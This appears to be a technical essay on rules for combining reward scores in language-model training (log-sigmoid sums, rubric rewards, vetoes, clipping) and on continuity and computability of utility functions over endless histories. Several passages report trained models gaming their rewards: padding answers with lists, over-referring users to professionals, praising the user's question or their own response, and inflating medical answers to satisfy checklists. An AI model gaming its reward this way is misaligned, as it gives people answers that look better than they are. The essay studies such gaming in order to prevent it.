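Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) instead limits harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as maximising average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a chosen level. Like Smith and colleagues' use of averages, this gives weak protection against rare disasters. One later version constrains the whole distribution of harm.

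OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each answer for helpfulness and safety, and combines the two in a way that behaves like a product. An answer needs both to score well overall, and one with a safety score of 0 gets nothing. An average of two scores from 0 to 1 would instead give 0.5 to complete instructions for something dangerous, and also to a flat refusal of an innocent question. The model can still do well when a full answer would be unsafe, because offering safe alternatives counts as helpful.

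*C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to modify molecules. It combines the scores for the required properties using their geometric mean rather than their ordinary average, because the geometric mean smoothly approximates the minimum.

### Adding log-sigmoids

Wang and colleagues proposed a sum that also favours balance. They measure each score r from a reference level, which is the score of an answer that is good enough, and transform the difference:

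u = log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r − reference)))).

They then add up the transformed scores. Far below the reference, u is almost equal to r − reference, and above it u levels off at 0.

Suppose two answers have the following scores, already measured from the reference levels.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Transformed scores | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −0.05 and −1.31 | −1.36 |
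| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.31 and −0.31 | −0.63 |

The two answers have the same plain sum, but the balanced answer has the higher transformed sum. Making the other answer more helpful could never put it ahead, because its harmlessness score already contributes −1.31 and a transformed score is never above 0.

The transformed sum resembles a requirement that every quality be acceptable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fraction inside each logarithm is the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference answer on that quality. If people judge the two qualities independently, the probability that they would prefer the answer on both is the product of the two probabilities. Adding the logarithms ranks answers by this product, which is 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26 for the unbalanced answer and 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 for the balanced one.

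Wang and colleagues have to assume the judgments are independent because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgments are correlated. If they were as closely correlated as possible, the probability of passing both tests would be the lower of the two individual probabilities, which is 0.73 for the balanced answer and 0.27 for the other. This is the minimum form, and it still ranks the balanced answer higher.

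The logarithm comes from the penalty for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(u/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. If u is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good enough, and γ is 1, this factor is the answer's chance of being good enough. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second answer rather than the first by about 10, compared with only 1.01 for training on transformed scores.

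But the preference for balance nearly disappears when every score is bad. Scores of (−3, −5) have a transformed sum of −8.06, and scores of (−4, −4) have a sum of −8.04. The curve is almost straight for scores this low, so a gain on one quality roughly offsets an equal loss on the other.

The reference levels act as weights. If a developer lowers the reference for helpfulness, that score levels off sooner and training focuses on harmlessness.

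Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using about 86,000 human comparisons. They compared it with a weighted sum, reporting the best of the nine weights they tried. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, kept out of training, scored it above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the original model. This was true even when the model had changed little and there was little gaming of the scores, so the advantage there probably came from balancing the two qualities. The measure favours their method, however, because an answer that is excellent on one quality and slightly below the median on the other does not count as a win.

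### Written rubrics

For tasks without a single correct answer, many developers now use a rubric, a written list of criteria for the answer to a particular prompt. Another language model, the judge, checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Their explicit method scores an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total weight of all the criteria for that prompt. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. An answer that misses an essential criterion can therefore make up for it by meeting an additional important criterion and an additional optional one.

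In their implicit method, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. They used an algorithm called GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on each kind of reward. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of answers (16 here) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer has the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

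Gunjal and colleagues found that the implicit method gave the best results overall, while fixed weighted sums gave more control but could be brittle. Their largest reported gains were over a judge that had no rubric. They reached up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. This comparison shows that a rubric helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule.

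Comparing the two rubric methods doesn't isolate the effect of how scores are combined either, because the implicit judge reads all the criteria together and may notice problems that a judge checking them one at a time would miss. A developer can read and correct the explicit weights, but can only guess how the implicit judge weighs a missed diagnosis against a kind tone.

### Vetoes, saturation and interactions

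Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, start from a weighted sum and list four ways to go beyond it:

- A veto cancels the rewards from all other criteria if the answer fails a critical one.
- Saturation gives a criterion diminishing returns once its score passes some level.
- Interaction terms let the value of one criterion depend on another.
- Reward shaping enlarges the differences between high scores, which might otherwise be too close together to guide learning.

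The last rule counteracts saturation because it raises the reward for excelling. A designer who uses both has to decide at what score one should stop applying and the other should start.

Huang and colleagues added a veto after their model learned to exploit some criteria early in training. The veto gives a score of zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or contains praise of itself, such as a note calling the response well structured. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. But the veto targets tricks they had already seen, so a model may still find others.

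They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on more than 5,000 examples, and its average score on seven writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5. They give no formulas for the four rules and no results with and without each one, so the gain is not evidence for any particular rule. Training only on creative tasks lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points, while training only on instructions slightly lowered emotional intelligence scores. To handle this conflict, they trained on instructions first and open-ended tasks later, instead of looking for a better formula.

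A faulty veto does more damage than a faulty item in a sum, because a veto can cancel everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a check for this. Before a rubric is final, a language model verifies that a reference answer meets every essential criterion. If the answer fails one, that criterion is wrong or unnecessary.

Interactions are well suited to cases where one criterion is a prerequisite for another. For example, the correct dose should earn little credit if the answer recommends the wrong drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and adjusts the scores of individual criteria before adding them up. A person or a model has to identify the dependencies for each prompt.

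### Medical advice under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the combining rule. The researchers kept the medical prompts and the training algorithm fixed, and in several comparisons they also kept the wording of the criteria the same. They trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right, for instance whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

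| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of unchanged criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the unchanged list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |
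| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using an overall score recovered almost 40%. Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference.

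Grouping criteria changes what the model learns by changing how much each improvement raises the score. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, which the model meets 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it meets 10% of the time. In an equally weighted sum, a gain of one percentage point on any of them raises the expected score by the same amount. If all three must hold and the chances are independent, a one-point gain on the hard criterion raises the expected score nine times as much as the same gain on an easy one, because 0.9 × 0.9 is nine times 0.9 × 0.1.

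By the same calculation, however, if the model meets all three criteria only 10% of the time, improving just one of them barely raises the reward. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so the model learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but coverage fell to 33.5.

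In the table, partial credit and a single overall score each worked about as well as requiring every criterion in a group, so the results do not show that a strict product is best. Under all three rewards, the judge no longer scores every criterion separately. It gives a single verdict on each group after reading its criteria together, which makes the effect of the arithmetic hard to separate from the effect of the judging. A cleaner test would collect a separate verdict on each criterion and multiply them afterwards.

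Grouping also did little to penalize answers that omitted the most important advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and checked how the rewards changed. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the sum by 7.3 points but lowered the reward for unchanged groups by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the two rewards by only 0.9 and 0.8, while a harmless paraphrase moved them by about 1. The rewritten groups did somewhat better, since the same deletion lowered their reward by 2.2. Each rewritten group ends with a clause that cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specific mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

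Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. In science, keeping the same criteria but changing how the judge combined them recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The loss in science is uncertain because, without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of pairs and another preferred them in 1%.

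None of the rewards brought medical appropriateness back to its original level. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as the best rewards. This training also lowered the model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 5 points, whereas training on rewards raised it. For a developer who only wants better medical answers, the choice between training on examples and training on a reward may matter more than the combining rule.

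### Changing only the arithmetic

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, kept the judge's scores fixed and changed only the calculation. Their judge gives a positive number if it judges that an answer meets a criterion and a negative number otherwise, with numbers further from zero for greater confidence. As with the town's safety scale, equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence, because a criterion that typically gets ±10 counts five times as much as one that typically gets ±2.

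Rescaling every criterion to the same range can make a combined score worse, even when the designer knows the right scale. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the criteria using the correct labels, the share of groups of answers that a small judge, Mistral-7B, put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small range often means that the judge is unsure, so stretching it also magnifies the judge's errors.

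The paper's own rule puts a floor and a ceiling on all the scores in a group of answers. It divides the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, then uses the low cluster's median as the floor and the high cluster's median as the ceiling. Suppose answer A scores 3, 3 and −4 on three criteria, and answer B scores −2, −2 and 12. A meets more criteria, but B has the higher raw total, 8 to 2. The rule sets the floor at −2 and the ceiling at 3, which changes the totals to 4 for A and −1 for B.

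The table gives the percentage of groups in exactly the right order on one dataset, with Mistral-7B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B as judges. The last column gives Mistral-7B's average WritingBench score after Fan and colleagues trained it on each reward. Its score before this training was 43.3.

| Rule | Mistral judge | Qwen judge | Writing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 75.3 | 84.9 | 45.8 |
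| Number of criteria judged met | 31.4 | 62.8 | – |
| Average of sigmoids | 74.6 | 85.1 | 48.5 |
| Average of clipped scores | 77.2 | 85.4 | 52.2 |

With the strong judge, three of the four rules were almost equally accurate. On separate test data, the raw average was slightly more accurate than the clipped one, at 81.6% compared with 81.0%. Counting criteria did badly because it produced many ties. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one improved the raw average's accuracy more than any change of rule did.

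The rules differed much more after training, when Qwen3.6-27B was the judge, possibly because GRPO uses how far apart rewards are as well as their order. A few extreme scores can therefore distort learning even when the ranking is correct.

The accuracy figures don't test whether a sum is the right form, because Fan and colleagues define the correct order by the number of criteria each answer meets. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead assume that all the criteria are signs of a single underlying quality. Their model estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. That assumption of a single quality suits a rubric for one skill, but not a conflict between helpfulness and safety.

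The measure of success can also favour one rule, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1 on following instructions, compared with 53.6 for one rewarded for the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 for one trained on an equal mixture of the two rewards. The researchers note that benchmarks for following instructions also require an answer to meet every criterion, and suggest that the judge's errors on individual criteria may add more noise to the fractional reward. According to *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), reducing a whole rubric to one number generally leaves the reward sparse or ambiguous. An all-or-nothing reward is usually zero on hard prompts, while a reward of 0.8 doesn't show which of five criteria the model missed.

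### Whether saturation prevents gaming

Some evidence suggests that saturation makes models exploit their scores less. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote more and more of their answers as lists. Models trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a doctor, a lawyer or another professional. Both habits were much less common with the transformed scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a sigmoid, which levels off at both ends, and also measures scores relative to a reference.

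Saturation mainly discourages tricks in answers that are already good. Suppose a pointless list adds 2 points to the raw score. The list raises the log-sigmoid by only 0.04 for an answer 3 points above the reference, but by 1.74 for an answer 3 points below it. So when a model can't write a good answer to a difficult prompt, training still rewards it for making a bad one look better, almost as much as it would without the transformation.

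A floor also weakens the protection against very bad scores. If a developer adds two ordinary sigmoids, an answer scoring (3, −6) totals 0.96 and one scoring (0, −1) totals 0.77, so the answer with a terrible score on one quality ranks higher. The log-sigmoid has no floor and reverses the ranking, with totals of −6.05 and −2.01. The same effect led to the sacrifice of the third worker in Mertens and colleagues' simulation, where further harm hardly counted once exposure was high.

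A ceiling reduces the incentive to cheat, but it also leaves little incentive to improve a very good answer, because the transformed reward barely distinguishes it from a brilliant one. A ceiling in the wrong place can stop learning early. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score. Measuring scores from a suitable reference without the log-sigmoid didn't help either, so the method needs both steps. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the sigmoid turned 23 of 24 scores into almost exactly 0 or 1, leaving few differences to learn from.

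Saturation also cannot correct a wrong score. The log-sigmoid always rises with the score, so if a reward model scores a confident falsehood above a careful answer, the falsehood still gets the higher reward after the transformation. Combining several scores can help if another score is lower for the falsehood, but not if they all share the mistake. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that no rule based only on a judge's scores can guarantee the right order. In the medical experiments, unrequested material still earned rewards even with the rewritten groups, and the model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800.

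## The button that must be pressed some day: continuity, smoothness and computability

A judge can read all of a language model's answer before scoring it, but a world history may go on forever, in which case nobody ever sees all of it. Some simple preferences over endless histories have a utility that no program can calculate, and some have no best plan.

The standard example is a button that someone can press on any day from now on. The utility of a history is 1 if anyone ever presses it and 0 otherwise. If xₜ is 1 when someone presses the button on day t and 0 otherwise, then U = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), the maximum form applied to infinitely many moments.

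In the procrastination paradox, pressing the button today gives a utility of 1, and so does pressing it tomorrow. An agent can therefore decide on any given day that waiting one more day loses no utility. If it waits every day for this reason, it never presses the button and ends up with a utility of 0, although no single decision was a mistake.

### Why a computable utility must be continuous

A utility function over endless histories is computable if some program can read any history day by day and, for any margin of error, stop with an estimate within that margin. The function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough from the start have nearly the same utility. Every computable utility function is continuous.

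1. Give the program a history and a margin ε. The program stops, so it has read only a finite number of days, say the first n.
2. Give it any other history with the same first n days. The program reads the same record, so it stops at the same point with the same estimate.
3. That estimate is within ε of both utilities, so the two utilities differ by at most 2ε.
4. Since ε can be as small as we like, the function is continuous.

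The button's utility function is neither continuous nor computable. Suppose a program could read any history day by day and estimate its utility to within ¼. Given the history in which nobody ever presses the button, where the utility is 0, the program must stop after some number of days n and give an estimate of at most ¼. It would give the same estimate for a history in which someone first presses the button on day n + 1, where the utility is 1.

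*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a 2015 post, shows the jump with a sequence of histories in which someone presses the button only on day 1, only on day 2, and so on. The later the press, the longer the history matches the one in which nobody ever presses the button. Every history in the sequence has a utility of 1, but the history they approach has a utility of 0. The function jumps only at that history, because once someone has pressed the button, later events don't change the utility.

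A continuous function can be uncomputable. Suppose that pressing the button on day n adds 2⁻ⁿ to the utility if the nth program in a list of all computer programs eventually stops, and nothing otherwise. The total is continuous, because all presses after day n together add at most 2⁻ⁿ. But anyone able to calculate it could tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

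If only finitely many different things can happen each day, continuity also limits how much the distant future can matter. For any margin ε, there is a date after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε. Call the beginning of a history "unsettled" if two of its possible continuations differ in utility by more than ε. If there were no such date, there would be unsettled beginnings of every length. Since there are only finitely many possible first days, infinitely many of these beginnings would share the same first day. Infinitely many of those would also share the same second day, and so on. These days would form an endless history whose beginnings are all unsettled, which continuity rules out.

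Requiring continuity excludes some familiar values. For example, someone who cares about average wellbeing over an endless history has a discontinuous utility function, because no finite number of days affects that average.

Under the same condition, a continuous utility function is also bounded. Events after some date can change the utility by at most 1, and there are only finitely many possible histories up to that date, so the utilities lie within a finite range. Boundedness matters because *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) showed that, under de Blanc's assumptions, if an agent with an unbounded utility function considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

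### Approximation from below

A program can still approximate the button's utility from below. It reads the history day by day, outputs 0 until it finds a press, and outputs 1 from then on. Its output never falls and eventually reaches the true utility. But while the output is 0, nobody can tell whether it will change. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls functions of this kind lower semicomputable.

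The reverse holds for a town that wants never to have a nuclear accident. Let the utility be 1 if no accident ever happens and 0 otherwise, which is the minimum form applied to infinitely many days. A program can approximate this utility from above by reporting 1 until it reads about an accident.

The accident function also jumps, but its jump gives no reason to postpone anything. Histories with a single accident all have a utility of 0, but as the accident happens later and later, they approach a history with no accidents, whose utility is 1. In the button example, good histories approach a bad one. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes allowing jumps of the accident kind and excluding those of the button kind, a condition called upper semicontinuity. The post claims that this condition resolves the procrastination paradox but omits the detailed proof.

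### As late as possible, but not never

Pressing the original button today, or on any other fixed day, is a best plan. Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant with no best plan. The first press on day t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing gives 0. Whatever day someone chooses, the next day would be better. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, since postponing every possible date by one day would raise the expected utility.

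The table compares both versions with versions that discount by the day of pressing, multiplying the utility by 0.99 for each day.

| Day of pressing | Any day will do | The later the better | Any day, discounted | The later the better, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
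| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, no plan is best, but an agent that commits to pressing the button on day 100 still gets within 0.01 of the highest conceivable utility. An agent that reconsiders every day is at greater risk of never pressing it, because on day 100 it would again prefer to wait.

Discounting makes both functions continuous, because the utility of a very late press is now close to that of no press. Each discounted version also has a best plan. But discounting changes the preferences. At a discount of 1% a day, someone who didn't care about the date now considers a press 69 days later only half as good. In the other version, days 10 and 11 tie for best at that rate, while day 32 is best at 0.1% a day. The original preference gives no basis for choosing between these rates.

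The discount doesn't have to be exponential. The usual argument for an exponential discount is that preferences should look the same from every starting date, but *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* points out that this argument is weaker if histories have a definite beginning. A utility of 1/t for pressing the button on day t would also be continuous. A deadline, such as counting only presses in the first million days, would be continuous too, but a press one day after the deadline would be worthless.

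### Desirability without complete histories

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses the button to argue against requiring utility functions to be computable, a requirement that seems harmless because an agent has to use its utility function in calculations. The requirement excludes the preference for pressing the button some day, which is easy to state and which someone could reasonably have. It also excludes the St Petersburg game, where a prize doubles with every coin toss until one lands heads, so the possible winnings have no upper limit.

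Demski's proposal to value events instead of complete worlds follows the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns a probability P and a desirability V directly to propositions. The desirabilities have to be consistent when someone splits a proposition E into cases according to whether A is true:

V(E) = [P(E and A) × V(E and A) + P(E and not A) × V(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose that an agent assigns probability ½ to never pressing the button, ¼ to pressing it on day 1, ⅛ to pressing it on day 2, and so on. The desirability of its situation is ½ at the start, ⅓ after one day without a press, and 1/1,025 after ten days. The agent can calculate all these numbers, although the utility function is uncomputable. The first two also satisfy the formula, since ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. Pressing the button now has a desirability of 1, so the agent presses it immediately.

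Demski does not claim to have solved the procrastination paradox. The kind of agent he favours would use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. If waiting has some real benefit, such an agent could procrastinate forever. It can always believe that it will stop procrastinating, because no finite number of days proves it wrong.

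### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replied that discontinuous utility functions seem strange and poorly motivated, and that an agent with one may have no optimal policy. In a later review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she added that researchers do not yet thoroughly understand agents with computable utilities, so it is too early to generalise.

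She also doubted that desirabilities are often computable when the utility function isn't. In her example, a machine picks a computer program at random by flipping coins, and presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of a press by any given date, because it can run all the short programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program ever stops, and no program can calculate it to arbitrary precision. The desirability of the starting situation is therefore uncomputable too. An agent can only approximate it from below, as with the original utility function.

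One possible answer comes from Demski's reply to another reader. In the usual theory, the probability that the button is ever pressed must equal the sum of the probabilities that it is pressed on each day. Demski would drop this requirement because an agent that can check only finitely many of its beliefs cannot enforce it.

Suppose the daily probabilities in Kosoy's example add up to 0.6. (The true sum depends on the programming language.) Without the requirement, the agent may give a probability of 0.7 to a press on some day. It can then calculate all its later beliefs. As the days pass without a press, its confidence that one will come falls towards (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 rather than zero. The extra 0.1 is the probability of a press on some day, but on no day in particular. A procrastinator has much the same belief about finishing a task, so dropping the requirement makes the agent's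 beliefs computable but allows the mistake described in the paradox.

Demski allows discontinuous utilities mainly because he doesn't want the theory to exclude preferences that people may have. He also had an untested intuition that a theory this broad could eventually help researchers prove the right guarantees about how agents learn. Where there is no best policy, he would look for one whose losses stay within some bound, such as pressing the button on day 100. To deal with procrastination, he would rely on human judgment. If people watching a system think it should press the button now and it waits, it is failing to do what they want. But people who eventually lose patience are applying something like a deadline, so this solution brings back part of what continuity requires.

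Other readers disagreed about whether such preferences are common. One imagined a computer that runs a program and pays its owner if the program ever stops. It would be reasonable for the owner to want the payment, although no general method can predict whether it will come. Another reader objected that the money would do the owner little good if it came after their death. If so, the owner's preference has a time limit, and their utility function is continuous.

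Demski later explained that he included computability in the view he was attacking because he wanted to make three points at once. Two of them are that beliefs can apply directly to propositions and that desirabilities can too, and neither depends on the button. Only the third concerns uncomputable utilities, and Kosoy's example shows that switching to propositions does not always make the calculations possible.

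### What continuity guarantees

Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists for an agent whose utility function over histories is continuous and non-negative, if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Their agent is a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises the expected sum of its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace that sum with the utility function.

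The reason is easiest to see for fixed plans. There is a series of plans whose values get closer and closer to the highest value that plans can approach. Only finitely many actions are available on day 1, so infinitely many of these plans share the same first action. Infinitely many of those share the same action on day 2, and so on. The plan that takes the shared action every day matches plans in the series for as many days as we like, so by continuity it has that highest value. In the variant where later is better, the series is "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on, and the shared action on every day is to wait. The construction therefore leads to never pressing, which is the worst plan of all. The continuity step fails because the utility jumps there.

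Continuity guarantees that a best plan exists, but it isn't necessary, since the original button has a best plan without it. A best plan may still be impossible to find, so Wyeth and Hutter investigate which values a program can approximate.

They have to deal with hypotheses that predict only part of a history, because some programs stop producing output. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point. Another is that the hypothesis says nothing about what comes next, in which case the agent can assume the worst possible continuation. Under this pessimistic rule, a program can approximate the value of a policy from below if two conditions hold:

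- The utility function is non-negative, continuous and itself approximable from below.
- The probabilities of histories under that policy are approximable from below.

If the environment's probabilities can be approximated from below, the value of the best policy can be too. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative.

The two interpretations can recommend different actions. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The reward on step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the ending is death, no more rewards follow, and always choosing the risky action is worth ⅔. If the agent instead assumes the worst continuation, it expects 1 per step after the ending, because that is the lowest possible reward. The risky policy is then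 worth 4/3 and looks better than the safe one. Assuming the worst therefore protects an agent only if the outcomes it considers possible include the worst one.

With only approximations from below, the agent also can't tell which of two policies is better. If the estimates so far are 0.6 and 0.5, the second may still overtake the first, and the agent can't know when the estimates are close to their final values.

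### Policies that may postpone forever

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that a program may be able to determine little about policies when timing doesn't matter. It studies objectives that reward an agent for gathering information. In one example, the agent can either wait or reveal a hidden bit. The paper considers objectives that meet two conditions. First, a policy never scores lower than another if its records could eventually reproduce everything the other's records would show. Second, revealing the bit at once scores higher than waiting forever.

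Any computer program can be turned into a policy. On day t, the agent runs the program for t steps. If the program has stopped and the bit is still hidden, the agent reveals the bit. Otherwise it waits. The agent can always work out its next action in finite time, so the policy is computable. If the program ever stops, the agent reveals the bit, and the policy must score as high as revealing it immediately. If the program never stops, the agent waits forever and gets the lower score. An algorithm that could estimate the score of every computable policy to any accuracy would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

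This is the same problem as the button, except that the agent reveals the bit instead of pressing the button. Both possible environments and the best policy are trivially simple. The difficulty comes entirely from treating a very late discovery as being as good as an early one. With a discount of 1% a day, a program could estimate the utility of any such policy to within 0.01 by simulating less than 460 days. Viteri and colleagues also note that choosing a good policy from a restricted set, or calculating rising lower bounds, may still be possible.

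A very small discount can lead to different choices than no discount at all. In the main example of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. If the objective is the amount of information the agent gains about the alarm, inspecting is best at every positive discount rate, however small. With no discount, every policy gains the same expected total of two bits, so the agent has no reason to inspect. There is also an abrupt change in the later-is-better button example. The best day to press the button moves further and further away as the discount rate approaches zero, and at zero there is no best day.

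### Smooth rules and jumping properties

Continuity in the history is easily confused with smoothness of the rule that combines properties. A rule is differentiable if its graph has no corners, so that small changes in the scores have predictable effects. It is Lipschitz, or has a bounded slope, if the utility never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the scores. The table shows that, for scores between 0 and 1, a rule can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

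| Rule | Continuous in the scores | Differentiable | Bounded slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Averaged square roots | Yes | Except at zero | No |
| 1 if safety is at least 0.4, otherwise 0 | No | No | No |

The minimum has a corner wherever the two lowest scores are equal. If friendship and safety are both 0.5, raising friendship alone adds nothing, but lowering it reduces the utility by the same amount. An optimiser is likely to end up at such a corner, because it raises the lowest score until that score equals the next lowest.

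A bounded slope limits how much a measurement error can change the utility. With the minimum, an error of 0.0001 in a score changes the utility by at most 0.0001. With a square root, the same error can change that score's component utility by 0.01 if the score is near zero.

A smooth combining rule doesn't prevent jumps in utility if one of the properties jumps. Suppose a utility function combines a friendship score, fixed at 0.5, with a second score that is 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. With an equally weighted sum, every history with a press has a utility of 0.75, however late the press comes, and the history without one has 0.25. The soft minimum −log(e^(−u₁) + e^(−u₂)) is smooth, but it also jumps by 0.5. Any rule that gives different values to "ever pressed" and "never pressed" produces a jump. To remove it, the designer has to change the property itself, for example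 by scoring how soon someone presses the button.

Combining infinitely many continuous properties can also produce a jump. Whether someone presses the button on day 7 depends only on the first seven days, so each xₜ is continuous. The maximum over any finite number of days is also continuous, but the maximum over all days is not. A weighted sum is continuous if the weights shrink fast enough, as in ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + ⅛x₃ + …, but then earlier presses count for more.

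### How much a slope bound helps with learning

A bounded slope lets us estimate a utility function from a finite number of answers. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the slope is at most 1, meaning that the utility changes by no more than the largest change in any single score. With one property, we only need to ask for the utility at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every score is within 0.1 of one of these, so using the nearest answer gives an error of at most 0.1.

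With ten properties, the same grid has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 points, as many as the full table for ten properties with five levels each. Choosing the points more cleverly doesn't help. The grid divides the range of scores into 5¹⁰ small cubes, and a function with a slope of at most 1 can be zero everywhere except for a bump or dip of 0.1 inside one of them. If nobody asks about the inside of that cube, any estimate for its centre will be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

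Requiring the function to be differentiable barely changes this, because rounding off the corners of the bump lowers it only slightly. Limiting how sharply the function can curve would allow a coarser grid, but the number of points would still grow exponentially with the number of properties. An additive form reduces the number much more. If the utility is a sum of ten component utilities whose slopes add up to at most 1, five values for each component, or 50 in all, keep the total error within 0.1.

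A practical system can use a slope bound with little computation if it has only one property to score. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) describes a recommender system for products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares. The system learns a person's utility for different returns from the order in which they click on the products in a list. It treats an earlier click as evidence that the person prefers that product's whole range of possible returns to those of products clicked later. After each list, it looks for the utility function closest to its previous estimate among those that fit the new comparisons.

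IncVNM assumes that utility never falls as the return rises, and that its slope is at most some number L. It approximates the utility function with straight lines between breakpoints. If the widest gap between breakpoints is h, the error is at most Lh/4. On a scale where both returns and utilities run from 0 to 1, a slope bound of 2 and gaps of 0.2 keep the error within 0.1, so the system only has to learn four values between the two ends. The slope bound also justifies rounding, because rounding every return to the nearest 0.01 changes the expected utility of a product by at most 0.005L.

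With fixed breakpoints, further clicks can't reduce the error below a certain level, and the straight lines between them may reverse a preference between two products. Wei and Liu therefore add a breakpoint for every rounded return the user has seen. Rounding limits the number of breakpoints, however many products there are.

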